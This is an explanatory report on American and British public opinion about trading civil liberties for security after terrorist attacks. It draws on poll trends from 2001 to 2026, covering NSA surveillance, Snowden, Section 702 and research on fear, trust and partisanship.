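
### Investigation or privacy?

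ABC News and the Washington Post asked a broader question over a longer period. They asked whether it was more important for the government to investigate possible terrorist threats, "even if that intrudes on personal privacy", or not to intrude, "even if that limits its ability to investigate". The table combines the trend in Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013) with the latest reading from Langer's *Worries About Terrorism Rise Post-Paris* (2015).

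| Date | Investigate threats (%) | Do not intrude (%) | Recent event |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | 79 | 18 | – |
| September 2002 | 78 | 18 | First anniversary of 9/11 |
| September 2003 | 73 | 21 | – |
| January 2006 | 65 | 32 | Disclosure of NSA wiretapping |
| 11 May 2006 | 65 | 31 | Disclosure of NSA phone records |
| 15 May 2006 | 67 | 30 | Disclosure of NSA phone records |
| September 2006 | 65 | 32 | Liquid explosives plot |
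| December 2006 | 63 | 34 | – |
| January 2010 | 75 | 23 | Failed Christmas Day bombing |
| November 2010 | 68 | 26 | Dispute over body scanners |
| June 2013 | 62 | 34 | First Snowden disclosures |
| July 2013 | 57 | 39 | Further Snowden disclosures |
| January 2015 | 63 | 32 | Attacks in Paris |

Support for investigation fell 6 points between June 2002 and September 2003. It then fell a further 8 points, but the question changed from "FBI" to "federal government" before the next poll, so nobody can tell how much of the later fall came from the new wording.

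The figure was 75% in January 2010, even though the bomber had killed nobody, and 68% ten months later. If the normal level was 63%, as in December 2006, the excess had shrunk from 12 points to 5, which gives a half-life of about eight months. This estimate is rough because there are no readings from the three years before the attempted bombing.

In ABC News/Washington Post polls, even at the lowest point, in July 2013, the share of people who put investigating "possible terrorist threats" ahead of privacy was 18 points larger than the share who put privacy first. But on Gallup's trade-off question, large majorities had been choosing civil liberties since 2002. The ABC News/Washington Post question was about intruding on privacy, while Gallup's was about violating basic liberties, and people apparently found intrusion easier to accept.

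### The first NSA disclosures

The public learned of the NSA's warrantless wiretapping in December 2005. In May 2006, USA Today reported that the agency was also collecting the phone records of millions of Americans (metadata, not the content of calls). The table compares how pollsters described the two programmes and includes questions from 2013.

| Date | Pollster | Description in the question | Approve or accept (%) | Disapprove or reject (%) |
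|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early January 2006 | ABC News/Washington Post | Listening to terrorism suspects' international calls and reading their e-mails, without court approval | 51 | 47 |
| Late January 2006 | ABC News/Washington Post | Same wording | 56 | 43 |
| March 2006 | ABC News/Washington Post | Same wording | 54 | 46 |
| May 2006 | Gallup | Obtaining phone companies' records to build a database of billions of numbers dialled by Americans | 43 | 51 |
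| May 2006 | CBS News | Collecting phone records to reduce the threat of terrorism | 51 | 44 |
| May 2006 | Opinion Dynamics/Fox News (registered voters) | Looking at Americans' calling patterns to detect terrorist activity, without listening in | 52 | 41 |
| May 2006 | ABC News/Washington Post | Analysing the records of tens of millions of Americans to find terrorism suspects, without listening in | 63 | 35 |
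| July 2006 | Harris | Requesting millions of phone records to investigate terrorism | 60 | 35 |
| June 2013 | Pew/Washington Post | Using secret court orders to track the calls of millions of Americans to investigate terrorism | 56 | 41 |
| August 2013 | AP-NORC | Collecting records of calls in the United States for potential use in future investigations | 32 | 56 |

In May 2006, approval of the phone records programme varied by 20 points between polls. Corning and Singer point out that the most favourable result came from a question that mentioned terrorism twice and included an assurance that nobody was listening. Gallup's question, which got the least favourable result, stressed the size of the database and mentioned terrorism only at the start.

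The disclosures did not turn the public against surveillance in 2006. Acceptance of the wiretapping rose slightly during January, and the share who put investigation ahead of privacy stayed between 63% and 67% all year. Many people also doubted that the phone records programme affected them. Only a quarter told CBS News they were at least somewhat concerned that the government might have their records, although 57% told Gallup they would feel their privacy had been violated if their phone company had given the government their records.

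Americans objected more to the president acting alone than to the monitoring itself. In Harris's July 2006 poll, 62% said the government should monitor the content of suspects' calls and e-mails only if Congress authorised it, while 35% said the president could order it himself. Since 52% favoured expanded monitoring, at least 14% of adults must have favoured it while wanting Congress to authorise it. Harris had told respondents nothing about how the programme operated, and more than half were unfamiliar with the collection of phone records.

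### What Snowden changed

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Pew concluded from a survey on 6 to 9 June that the revelations had not changed people's fundamental views. It was too early to tell, because the first story had appeared only the day before the interviews began, and 35% said they were not following the news about phone records at all.

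Later polls found a larger effect. The share who put investigation first fell from 62% to 57% by July, a change at the edge of sampling error. In August, AP-NORC repeated its 2011 questions about warrantless surveillance. Opposition to listening to calls within the United States had risen from 65% to 71%, and opposition to reading e-mails sent within the country from 55% to 62%. Opposition to monitoring Americans' internet searches had risen most, from 37% to 50%.

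Snowden's disclosures are the most likely cause of the drop in support. Barack Obama was president during both polls, and the share of people concerned about falling victim to terrorism had hardly changed (32% in 2011 and 30% in 2013). Support for monitoring calls and e-mails abroad had not changed either, so people had not become more hostile to surveillance in general. But the polls were two years apart, and coverage of the tenth anniversary of 9/11 could have raised support in 2011.

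Fear of terrorism seems to have kept support from falling. Among people who were at least somewhat worried about terrorism, 54% favoured monitoring internet searches in both years, while support among those who worried less fell from 45% to 36%.

As in 2006, people also wanted more supervision. A secret court decided how the NSA could use the data without hearing from a lawyer who argued against the government. Only 12% favoured this arrangement, while 68% wanted the court to appoint such a lawyer, and support for this was nearly equal across the parties.

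### The Islamic State, Paris and San Bernardino

The shift towards privacy did not last long. In January 2015, after the rise of ISIS the year before, gunmen in Paris attacked the magazine Charlie Hebdo and a kosher supermarket. Within days, the share of Americans who put investigation ahead of privacy returned to 63%, a year and a half after its low point. Langer reports that the share worried about a major attack in the United States rose from 71% in October 2014 to 76%.

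People who were very worried about a major attack put investigation ahead of privacy by 75% to 21%, while those who were not worried put privacy first by 51% to 44%. This does not prove that worry changed anyone's mind, since people who favour strong policing may also be quicker to see danger.

The second wave of attacks in Paris, in November 2015, and the San Bernardino shooting that December appeared to have a larger effect. In August 2013, Americans were evenly divided, 46% to 45%, on letting the government analyse internet activity and communications without a warrant to look for links to terrorism. Eleven days after San Bernardino, 56% favoured warrantless surveillance of internet communications and 28% opposed it (Swanson 2015, *AP-NORC Poll*). The share at least somewhat concerned about becoming victims of an attack had doubled to nearly six in ten. AP-NORC switched to a mostly online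 panel between the two polls, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Adults under 30 were an exception. Only a third of them supported warrantless internet surveillance in December 2015, compared with nearly two-thirds of older adults. Their support had been about the same before the attacks, at 32% in 2013.

In August 2021, an AP-NORC poll found that fewer than three in ten adults of all ages accepted warrantless analysis of internet communications. Support had roughly halved in less than six years. The change from telephone to online interviews cannot explain this fall, because the 2015 and 2021 polls used the same panel. There are no readings in between, so it is unclear how soon after the attacks support began to drop.

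### A change of president

The parties appeared to switch positions on NSA surveillance when the presidency passed from Bush to Obama. The table shows Pew's comparison of the 2006 wiretapping question with the 2013 phone records question. It also includes a question Pew asked in the same words in 2002 and 2013, about whether the government should be able to monitor everyone's e-mail and online activity if officials say this might prevent attacks.

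| Question and date | President | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA programme acceptable, January 2006 | Bush | 75 | 37 | 44 |
| NSA programme acceptable, June 2013 | Obama | 52 | 64 | 53 |
| Should be able to monitor everyone's e-mail, July 2002 | Bush | 53 | 41 | 45 |
| Should be able to monitor everyone's e-mail, June 2013 | Obama | 45 | 53 | 38 |

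On the NSA programmes, Republicans went from 38 points more favourable than Democrats to 12 points less favourable, a swing of 50 points. On e-mail, the swing was 20 points. The e-mail figure is the fairer test of the effect of party, because the two NSA questions described different programmes. It may still understate that effect, since Democrats were less hostile to Bush in the first year after the attacks than they were by 2006. The 2013 e-mail figures also come from small samples of Republicans and Democrats, with margins of error of 8 to 9 points.

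Overall support for monitoring e-mail was 45% both times, eleven years apart, despite a change of president and the Snowden leaks. Democrats had moved in one direction and Republicans and independents in the other, so the totals didn't show the change in opinion.

Party loyalty does not fully explain support for surveillance. In December 2015, under Obama, 67% of Republicans supported warrantless internet surveillance, compared with 55% of Democrats. Fear of Islamist attacks, which was stronger among Republicans, apparently outweighed their distrust of the president. By August 2021, under Joe Biden, Republicans were again more likely than Democrats to oppose surveillance of domestic phone calls (74% to 62%) and internet searches (59% to 46%).

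By then Republicans had another reason for suspicion. *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, AP-NORC poll says* (Merchant and Fingerhut, 2023) describes Republican officials' growing distrust of the FBI, which they attacked for misleading the surveillance court while investigating Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Trump and other leading Republicans also accused the intelligence agencies of targeting conservatives.

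### Ten years of AP-NORC questions

The next table shows responses over time to AP-NORC's questions about surveillance without a warrant. Most of the 2021 results come from Tucker and Fingerhut, but the percentages in favour of monitoring calls and e-mails inside the country come from the Daily Caller News Foundation (2021).

| Surveillance without a warrant | Favour, 2011 (%) | Favour, 2013 (%) | Favour, 2021 (%) | Oppose, 2011 (%) | Oppose, 2021 (%) |
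|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls within the United States | 23 | – | 14 | 65 | About 67 |
| E-mails within the United States | 30 | – | 17 | 55 | About 67 |
| Internet searches, including by citizens | About 50 | – | About 25 | 37 | About 50 |
| Calls outside the United States | 49 | 49 | 28 | – | 44 |
| E-mails between people outside the United States | 47 | 47 | 27 | 30 | 46 |

Opposition to monitoring domestic calls was already so high in 2011 that it had little room to grow. Support for foreign surveillance did not change in the first months of the Snowden disclosures, but it fell by 20 points or more after 2013. Merchant and Fingerhut report that support for listening to calls abroad was still 28% in March 2023, so the decline seems to have stopped by 2021.

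The change of method exaggerates some of these falls. In 2021, 27% neither favoured nor opposed monitoring calls abroad, and people tend to choose a middle answer more when they can see it on a screen. In 2011 and 2013, AP-NORC's questions presented the measures as responses to terrorist threats, while its accounts of the 2021 poll refer more broadly to threats against the United States. Pew's 2013 experiment suggests that leaving out a mention of terrorism could lower support by several points. But opposition to reading foreigners' e-mails rose by 16 points, which is hard to attribute to method alone.

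Support for surveillance cameras held up better. More than 70% of Americans favoured them in public places in both 2011 and 2013, and about 60% did in 2021. The 2021 figure is close to the 63% who wanted more cameras in a September 2001 Harris poll.

### Section 702

The current dispute concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies collect the electronic communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person, as NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) explains. When those foreigners communicate with Americans, the agencies collect the Americans' messages too. The FBI can then search the stored data, without a warrant, for information about Americans. Whether the Constitution allows these searches is disputed. Brookings' *A key intelligence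 law expires in April* notes that a federal appeals court opinion in 2019 and a district court ruling in 2024 supported the argument for requiring a warrant, but the surveillance court rejected it.

Few voters want the law to continue unchanged. In March 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked 1,251 likely voters what Congress should do. According to Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 12% wanted renewal without reforms, 37% wanted renewal only with restrictions on buying personal data, and 37% wanted no renewal. Demand Progress, which commissioned the poll and campaigns against the law, stressed the 12%, but 49% would renew it in some form. The poll offered no option for requiring a warrant, the reform at the centre of the debate in Congress.

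A Reuters/Ipsos poll from the end of August 2026, reported by The Standard, found that 65% opposed letting intelligence agencies monitor citizens' electronic communications without a warrant. AP-NORC found about the same level of opposition to monitoring domestic calls in 2011 and 2021. The Reuters/Ipsos poll is weaker evidence of views on Section 702 itself, because the law forbids the agencies to target Americans and the question did not mention that Americans' messages are collected along with foreigners' messages. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel who supports the law, told Merchant and Fingerhut that some of the subject is too technical for the public to understand easily.

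Politicians have changed sides more openly than voters. In 2024, Trump demanded that Congress "KILL FISA", but in March 2026, as president, he called for an 18-month extension without changes. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, voted for renewal under Biden and opposed it under Trump. Darrell Issa, a Republican who had voted against renewal, told reporters that the reforms were working. In the March poll, only 17% of Republican voters and 9% of Democrats wanted renewal without reforms, as Trump did.

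Section 702 expired in June 2026 after a short extension. Tuccille (2026), in *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702 Surveillance*, attributes the deadlock to privacy concerns in both parties and a dispute over the next director of national intelligence. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had warned that the terrorist threat was the highest it had ever been. Existing collection could still continue until March 2027, according to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for limits on the law. Demand Progress' *Don't hand Trump warrantless mass surveillance powers in year-end defense budget!* says that in November the administration was trying to renew the law through the annual defence bill.

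## Did support fall because of less fear, less trust or party politics?

In the years after 2001, Americans became less afraid of terrorism, lost trust in their government and went back to disagreeing along party lines. Any of these changes could explain why many of them became less willing to give up civil liberties. Lower trust fits the evidence better than lower fear, although the one survey that followed the same people over time was too small to be conclusive. Party loyalty changed who supported security measures more than it changed how many did.

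### Threat and trust in late 2001

In the first wave of the National Civil Liberties Survey, people who worried about another attack or trusted the federal government were more willing to give up liberties. Davis and Silver found that worry lowered support for civil liberties mainly among people who had at least some trust in the government.

Davis illustrated this with regression, which estimates how strongly one factor is related to another while holding other factors constant. He predicted that people who felt threatened and always trusted the government would choose liberty over security on 46% to 50% of the questions, compared with 67% to 72% for people who did not feel threatened and never trusted the government.

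People accept wider police powers only if they believe that the danger is real and that the government will use the powers against it. Bruce Russett of Yale University, who reviewed Davis's work for the Independent Institute, concludes that people will keep trading liberty for security only while they feel threatened and trust the government. If he is right, a government that loses the public's trust can lose support for its measures even while people are still afraid.

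The predictions do not prove that threat and trust reinforced each other, because two separate effects would produce about the same gap. In a simpler version of Davis's regression, each step up a four-point scale of concern about another attack lowered a person's liberties score by 4.7 points, or about 14 points from bottom to top. Each step up a trust scale running from 2 to 8 lowered it by 1.1 points, or about 7 points from bottom to top. The total of 21 points is within the 17 to 26 points that separate the predictions above. When Davis added a term for the combined effect, the regression still explained 20% of the variation in scores, and he did not mark the new term as statistically significant. Threat and trust were each clearly associated with greater willingness to give up liberties, but it is less certain that threat mattered mainly among people who trusted the government.

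Fear and trust are also hard to separate because fear can change trust. Whites and Latinos who were more concerned about another attack trusted the government more, but African Americans who were more concerned trusted it less. Davis suggests that in a national crisis, African Americans may feel threatened by the government as well as by terrorists. *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, a study of opinion on terrorism and three other issues, also concludes that anxiety can lead people to trust the government more.

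Threat affected people of all political views. Davis predicted that extreme liberals would choose liberty on 74% of questions if they were not at all concerned about an attack and 64% if they were very concerned. For extreme conservatives, the figures were 66% and 50%. Very worried liberals were slightly less protective of liberties than unworried conservatives. Worry went with a larger drop among conservatives, so the gap between the two groups was wider among worried people. Political scientists still disagree about whether libertarians or authoritarians are more likely to compromise democratic values under threat (Stevens and Banducci, 2022).

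### The fall in trust

In October 2001, 60% of Americans trusted the federal government, a level pollsters had not recorded in the previous three decades, according to Pew Research Center. By 2005, after the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina, trust had fallen to 31%, and in April 2021 it was 24%. The decline began almost at once. In polls that Davis compiled, trust rose from 30% in March 2001 to 65% just after the attacks, then fell to 49% in December, by which time nearly half of the increase had disappeared.

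A decline in fear can't easily explain the sharpest drop in willingness to give up liberties, the 14-point fall on Gallup's trade-off question between January and September 2002. Americans were about as likely to expect another attack that September as in mid-December 2001, and no less worried about their families than in late November 2001. The approaching anniversary may have raised fear in September, but willingness still fell.

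Confidence in the government did drop during those months. In ABC News/Washington Post polls, 66% of respondents were confident in September 2001 that the government could prevent further attacks. The share dipped and recovered that autumn, then fell by more than 20 points after January 2002. This question was about the government's competence, and someone who doubted it could have concluded that the government needed more powers. But the drop in confidence fits the timing of the decline in support that Gallup measured much better than changes in fear do.

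Falling trust explains support less well after 2002, when trust kept falling but answers to Gallup's trade-off question hardly changed. The share of Americans who said the Bush administration had gone too far tracked trust more closely, growing as trust fell. Americans who lost trust seem to have turned against what the government had done more than against the idea of sacrificing liberties.

### Following the same people

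Davis interviewed some people more than once, so he could test these explanations more directly. If fading fear made people more protective of liberties, those whose fear fell most should have shifted most toward protecting them. He used regression to relate the change in each person's liberties score to changes in their sense of national threat, trust in government and patriotism, controlling for their starting attitudes, ideology, race and sex.

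The table shows how much a person's liberties score changed with each step up in threat or trust. A negative number means a move towards security. The 95% confidence margins are calculated from Davis's standard errors.

| Change in the person's attitude | First to second wave (520 people) | Second to third wave (275 people) |
|---|---|---|
| One step more national threat | −0.4 (±2.5) | −2.1 (±3.0) |
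| One step more trust in government | −0.9 (±1.0) | −2.4 (±1.4) |

Changes in threat did not significantly predict changes in willingness to accept less liberty for more security in either period. Changes in trust did, but only between the second and third waves. The level of trust at the start of each period also predicted how willingness changed. Each extra step of trust in the first wave was associated with a move of 3.1 points towards security by the second, and each extra step in the second wave with a move of 1.5 points by the third.

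Perceived threat also became a weaker predictor of support for civil liberties, as people who still expected an attack came to hold views closer to everyone else's. Among returning respondents, the correlation between perceived national threat and support for liberties weakened from −0.24 in the first wave to −0.22 in the second and −0.13 in the third.

Fear may still have mattered despite these results. Between the second and third waves, the estimated effect of one step on the threat scale was almost as large as that of one step on the trust scale, but its margin of error was twice as wide. With so few people, Davis could easily have missed a real effect. The people who came back for the third wave were also less worried, less conservative, older and better educated than those who did not. If fear affected support most among the people who left, the panel would understate its effect.

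Davis's panel is good evidence that trust in government and willingness to trade liberty for security fell together in the same people, but weak evidence that one caused the other. Davis measured both changes at the same two interviews, so he could not tell which came first. Some people might have become less willing first, then stopped trusting the government because they were angry about detention without trial. Davis himself attributes the loss of trust partly to the Patriot Act and the challenge to civil liberties, which makes this order plausible.

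### Threat, anxiety and anger

People who see a danger to the country do not always feel frightened, though polls often treat the two as the same thing. Four political scientists at Stony Brook University separated them in *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (Huddy, Feldman and colleagues, 2005). They surveyed 1,549 adults by telephone between early October 2001 and early March 2002, interviewing about 100 new people each week.

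To measure perceived threat, the researchers asked how concerned people were about another attack on the country, about biological or chemical weapons, and about harm to themselves, friends or relatives. To measure anxiety, they asked how often people had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened when thinking about the attacks and the US response. They also asked how far the attacks had shaken people's sense of safety, and the answers reflected both threat and anxiety. Perceived threat was much more common than anxiety. While 86% were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, only 30% had felt frightened sometimes or very often. The two measures were correlated at 0.57, but many people perceived a serious threat without feeling very anxious.

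The table shows the estimated change in support for each policy, in percentage points, as threat or anxiety went from low to high. The estimates are for a politically moderate white man who was average in other respects.

| Policy or judgement | Effect of high threat | Effect of high anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Military action against terrorists | +21 | −14 |
| Approval of President Bush | +10 | −8 |
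| Special surveillance of Arabs and Arab Americans | +23 | +1 |
| More security checks on Arab visitors | +19 | +11 |
| Tighter visa restrictions | +19 | −5 |

Anxiety had no statistically significant effect on support for the last three policies. Huddy and colleagues argue that anxious people avoid risk, so they opposed military action that could provoke another attack. People who perceived a threat but felt calmer wanted to strike back. Surveillance of Arabs carried little personal risk for most respondents, so anxiety gave them no reason to oppose it.

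Some people may have reported anxiety because they already disliked the US response, which the question mentioned. To check this, in October 2002 the researchers asked the same people how they felt about terrorists, without mentioning the US response. Those who had been anxious before were generally anxious again, and anxious people were also more likely to oppose war with Iraq. This makes the objection less convincing, but the survey still can't prove that either emotion caused anyone's views.

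These results help explain why support for security measures outlasted the panic. People's worry about their own families faded within weeks, but Davis found that it had no significant effect on their willingness to give up liberties once he accounted for their sense of threat to the country. That sense of threat was related to willingness, and it faded much more slowly. Huddy and colleagues also found that perceived threat and anxiety fell slightly until the new year and then levelled off, while support for the government's security policies did not change during the survey.

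Anger may have sustained support too. Three weeks after the attacks, 87% of Americans told Pew they felt angry about them. Jennifer Lerner, a psychologist then at Carnegie Mellon University, and several colleagues tested the effects of anger and fear in a national experiment. They used pilot tests to find news clips that reliably triggered a particular emotion, according to her account, which Schneier (2008) reproduces in *Security Perception*.

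*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* found that fear raised people's estimates of the risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger had the opposite effect. The pattern was the same whether the researchers had induced the emotion or people already felt it. Men gave lower risk estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of that gap. The 973 participants, aged 13 to 88, were apparently the same group that Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) surveyed through their home televisions in November 2001 for *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*.

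*Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (ScienceNOW, 2003) reports that angry people supported tougher policies than frightened people did, even though they saw less risk. Someone could therefore think another attack unlikely and still want a harsh response. The researchers induced these emotions with news clips, so this is better evidence of cause than a survey correlation. But a news clip changes mood only briefly, so the experiment can't show how much anger contributed to opinion years later.

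### The return of party division

Democrats and Republicans were unusually united just after the attacks. In June 2001, 30% of Democrats and 92% of Republicans approved of Bush's performance. By late September, Pew Research Center found that 78% of Democrats and 96% of Republicans approved. Three years later, fewer than 20% of Democrats approved, while more than 85% of Republicans still did.

Views on civil liberties divided more slowly. The next table shows the average percentage of questions in the National Civil Liberties Survey on which each group chose liberty.

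| Party identification | First wave, 2001–02 (%) | Second wave, 2003 (%) | Third wave, 2004 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrats | 64 | 63 | 72 |
| Weak Democrats | 63 | 61 | 64 |
| Independents | 63 | 62 | 68 |
| Weak Republicans | 58 | 51 | 56 |
| Strong Republicans | 51 | 43 | 49 |

The gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans grew from 13 points to 23. By 2003, Republicans had moved 7 or 8 points towards security, while Democrats had hardly changed. By 2004, strong Democrats had moved 9 points towards liberty, and Republicans had moved most of the way back. Over the whole period, only strong Democrats and independents became clearly more protective of civil liberties.

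Some of the original party gap reflected ideology. In the first wave, party made no significant difference once Davis accounted for ideology, threat, trust and patriotism. It did make a significant difference among new respondents in 2003 and 2004, but in the panel it became significant only in the third wave.

Party conflict probably did not start the decline that Gallup recorded in 2002 in Americans' willingness to accept less liberty for more security. That January, Democrats and Republicans still approved of Bush's handling of terrorism at similar rates. Party better explains what happened later, when support rose in some groups and fell in others while the totals changed little.

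The trust and party explanations partly overlap. Russett notes that Democrats' trust in the government, then led by Republicans, fell as they became less willing to restrict liberties. When Barack Obama became president, Democrats and Republicans appeared to switch positions on NSA surveillance. If trust mostly means trust in the party in power, a change in the president's party can raise support among one party's voters and lower it among the other's, leaving the national total about the same. But partisanship can't explain why trust stayed low under presidents of both parties.

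### Did the public or its leaders lead?

Mueller and Stewart argue in their Cato Institute paper that officials making counterterrorism policy were mostly responding to the public's fear. They say politicians and the media offer people many dangers to worry about, and people choose among them. Americans accepted warnings about terrorism but were largely unmoved by those about genetically modified food, and many ignored those about global warming.

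Their best evidence comes from attempts to reduce fear. In early 2015, Obama said that ISIS did not threaten the existence of the United States. A year later, 77% of people who had been following the issue said ISIS was a serious threat to the country's existence or survival. Fear of terrorism also persisted as official warnings became less alarming and, until the rise of ISIS, as media attention declined. If leaders had created the fear, it should have faded when they talked about terrorism less.

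However, Obama's remarks were a weak test. Mueller and Stewart call his effort almost embarrassingly modest and report that his advisers kept him from saying more. The attacks in Paris and San Bernardino also took place that year, so his remarks could have had some effect that the attacks then erased.

Mueller and Stewart also point to the summer of 2001, when Americans became alarmed about shark attacks even though officials tried to calm them. No industry was promoting that fear, and the authorities eventually responded by banning shark feeding. But a political scientist in Rubin's *Freedom and Order* (2011) blames that alarm on news media "grasping at straws". The episode may show only that officials cannot always overcome alarming news coverage.

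Rubin argues that presidents and prime ministers drive the laws that restrict liberties after attacks. Public fear gives them an opportunity, but they decide whether to use it and how to describe the threat. He compares the six weeks it took to pass the Patriot Act with the year between the Oklahoma City bombing and President Bill Clinton's signing of a major counterterrorism law in 1996. The comparison shows that attacks don't automatically lead to new powers, but it can't isolate the president's role because the 2001 attacks killed far more people and caused much more fear. Rubin is also explaining legislation, and a president could control what Congress considers without changing what the public thinks.

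Some evidence suggests that leaders also influenced opinion. In October 2002, while the administration was making its case against Iraq, 66% of Americans told Pew that Saddam Hussein had helped the 9/11 terrorists. He had not, and fear of al-Qaeda alone seems unlikely to have produced that belief. The jump in personal worry in early February 2003 came around the time the government raised its alert level to orange, the second highest. Davis points out that officials can hardly tell people to be vigilant without making them feel more vulnerable, even if they don't mean to frighten anyone.

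Most terrorism alerts had little lasting effect on public fear. Pew Research Center reports that concern about another attack stayed fairly steady through numerous orange alerts, and was elevated only once between 2002 and 2010, in February 2003. Warnings may work mainly on people who are already receptive. Mueller and Stewart cite experiments by Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza in which reminding people of terrorism increased their support for coercive measures, most of all among those who were already worried. Leaders therefore have some power to revive fear, but this evidence doesn't show that they created it.

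Polling on the night of 11 September found that more than half of Americans were already worried about themselves or their families. Officials had had only a few hours to influence anyone, so the attacks themselves must have caused most of that fear.

The polls also show that the government did not simply do what the public asked. In the week of the attacks, most people wanted a national identity card, which the government never introduced, and opposed having their own calls and e-mails monitored. Three weeks later, Bush authorised the NSA's warrantless surveillance and kept it secret, so the public could not have demanded it. Officials chose this programme themselves, though fear may well have led the public to demand some kind of action.

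Polls taken weeks apart can't show who kept people afraid. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell accused Iraq of hiding weapons. The orange alert began two days later, and much of the country was expecting a war. Any of these could have raised worry that month. A survey with new interviews every week, like the one by Huddy and colleagues, is better for separating these causes, but interviewing 100 people a week gives a margin of error of about 10 points. A speech or alert would usually have to change opinion by more than that for its effect to be detectable.

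## Did opinion follow the same path after other shocks?

People also became more willing to accept limits on liberty after other terrorist attacks, but the change was usually smaller than after 9/11, and how long it lasted varied widely. The reaction to the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 was nearly as strong at first but seems to have disappeared within a year. British support for restrictions rose more slowly after the London bombings of 2005 and was still high two or three months later. The COVID-19 pandemic, which had no human enemy, gives the clearest evidence that fear itself makes people more willing to give up rights.

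### Oklahoma City

On 19 April 1995, an American, Timothy McVeigh, blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. That month, the Los Angeles Times asked whether the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. Among people with an opinion, 53% said yes. A different pollster, Princeton Research Associates, asked the same question in March 1996 and April 1997 and found 32% both times.

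The initial reaction to the Oklahoma City bombing was not much weaker than the one to 9/11, when nearly 18 times as many people died. Pew's figure for September 2001 was 61% of people with an opinion. The two reactions differed more in how long they lasted. About two years after 9/11, 47% of people with an opinion still thought sacrifices necessary, so half of the 29-point rise above the 1997 level remained. After Oklahoma City, a 21-point excess had disappeared in eleven months.

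The two polls after Oklahoma City give a rough upper limit on the half-life. If 32% was the floor, sampling error could have hidden a remaining excess of about 3.5 points in March 1996. The excess had therefore shrunk at least sixfold in eleven months. That is about 2.6 halvings, so the half-life was at most a little over four months. The change of pollster makes this limit less certain, but even if the Los Angeles Times's methods had added 5 points to its figure, the limit would rise only to about five months.

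Two other questions, each asked twice by the same pollster, show no such fall. The Los Angeles Times found that 57% of people with an opinion were willing to give up some civil liberties in April 1995 and 58% in August 1996. Gallup asked whether people would support increasing government surveillance of US citizens or thought it was going too far. Support rose from 38% in April 1995 to 47% in July 1996.

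New shocks probably affected the later poll results. In July 1996, an airliner exploded off New York, and many people at first blamed a bomb. Later that month, a bomb went off at the Atlanta Olympics. Willingness to accept less liberty could have fallen and risen again between the two polls. If that summer's events also raised the share who thought sacrifices necessary, the increase had disappeared by April 1997.

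The Oklahoma City bombing lacked several things that kept terrorism in the news after 2001. Police arrested McVeigh on the day of the bombing, no foreign organisation threatened to strike again, and the country did not go to war. The bombing also didn't change most Americans' daily routines, whereas every air traveller faced new security rules after 9/11. Any of these differences could explain the shorter reaction, but we can't tell which from a single case.

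### The average effect of an attack

*How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes*, a meta-analysis by the political scientist Amélie Godefroidt, combines 326 studies of terrorism and political attitudes, conducted between 1985 and 2020 with more than 400,000 respondents. Godefroidt converted their 1,733 estimates into correlations so that she could compare studies that used different scales.

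Terrorism had a correlation of 0.131 with what she calls a conservative shift, which includes support for tougher security policies, authoritarian attitudes and right-wing parties. She equates this to a move of about 7 points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the Republican Party. The correlation with support for security at the expense of civil liberties was somewhat higher, at 0.164.

Many of these studies only compared people who felt threatened with people who did not, so they do not show how an attack changes opinion. Other studies tested exposure to a specific attack, either by comparing interviews from before and after it or by showing people news about it. In those studies, the correlation between exposure and a conservative shift was lower, at 0.072, or about 4 points by Godefroidt's conversion.

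The meta-analysis has much less evidence on how long these effects last, because only 22 of the studies, or 7%, were longitudinal. The correlation between exposure to terrorism and conservative shifts was 0.084 in studies that asked about attitudes at least a day after exposure and 0.137 in those that asked immediately, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Godefroidt's results give some support to the idea that a foreign or Islamist enemy matters. The correlation with a conservative shift was 0.130 for Islamist terrorism and 0.076 for other terrorism. However, she found few studies of attacks by anyone other than Islamists, and only 2% of her estimates concerned the extreme right. The strong first reaction to the Oklahoma City bombing also shows that a domestic attack can have a large effect, at least for a while.

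9/11 differs most clearly from other attacks in how strongly people rallied behind their leaders and institutions. Studies that explicitly mentioned 9/11 found an average correlation of 0.224 between terrorism and this rally effect, while other studies found 0.061. *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust* (Naegel, Nivette and Czymara, 2024) reports that much of the European evidence for such rallies came from unusual cases such as the 2015 Charlie Hebdo attack. If exceptional trust in government helped to sustain Americans' willingness to give up liberties, that willingness should fade sooner after most other attacks.

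### Britain after the London bombings

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's underground trains and a bus. Interviews for that year's British Social Attitudes Survey, which included questions about counterterrorism, were already under way. *Wait and see?* (Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic, 2021) compares people interviewed before the attack with similar people interviewed afterwards. Nobody had chosen an interview date with the bombings in mind, so the attack is the most likely cause of any sudden difference between the two groups.

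The researchers combined the answers into two indexes. One measured support for limits on privacy and expression, such as monitoring phones and email, banning protests and requiring identity cards. The other measured support for denying suspects legal protections, such as by detaining them without charge, torturing them or trying them without a jury. The table shows how much each index rose above its average before the attack.

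| Period after the bombings | Limits on privacy and expression | Denial of legal protections |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Not significant | Not significant |
| Rest of the first month | +18.8% | +21.0% |
| Second month to late November | +19.6% | +13.6% |

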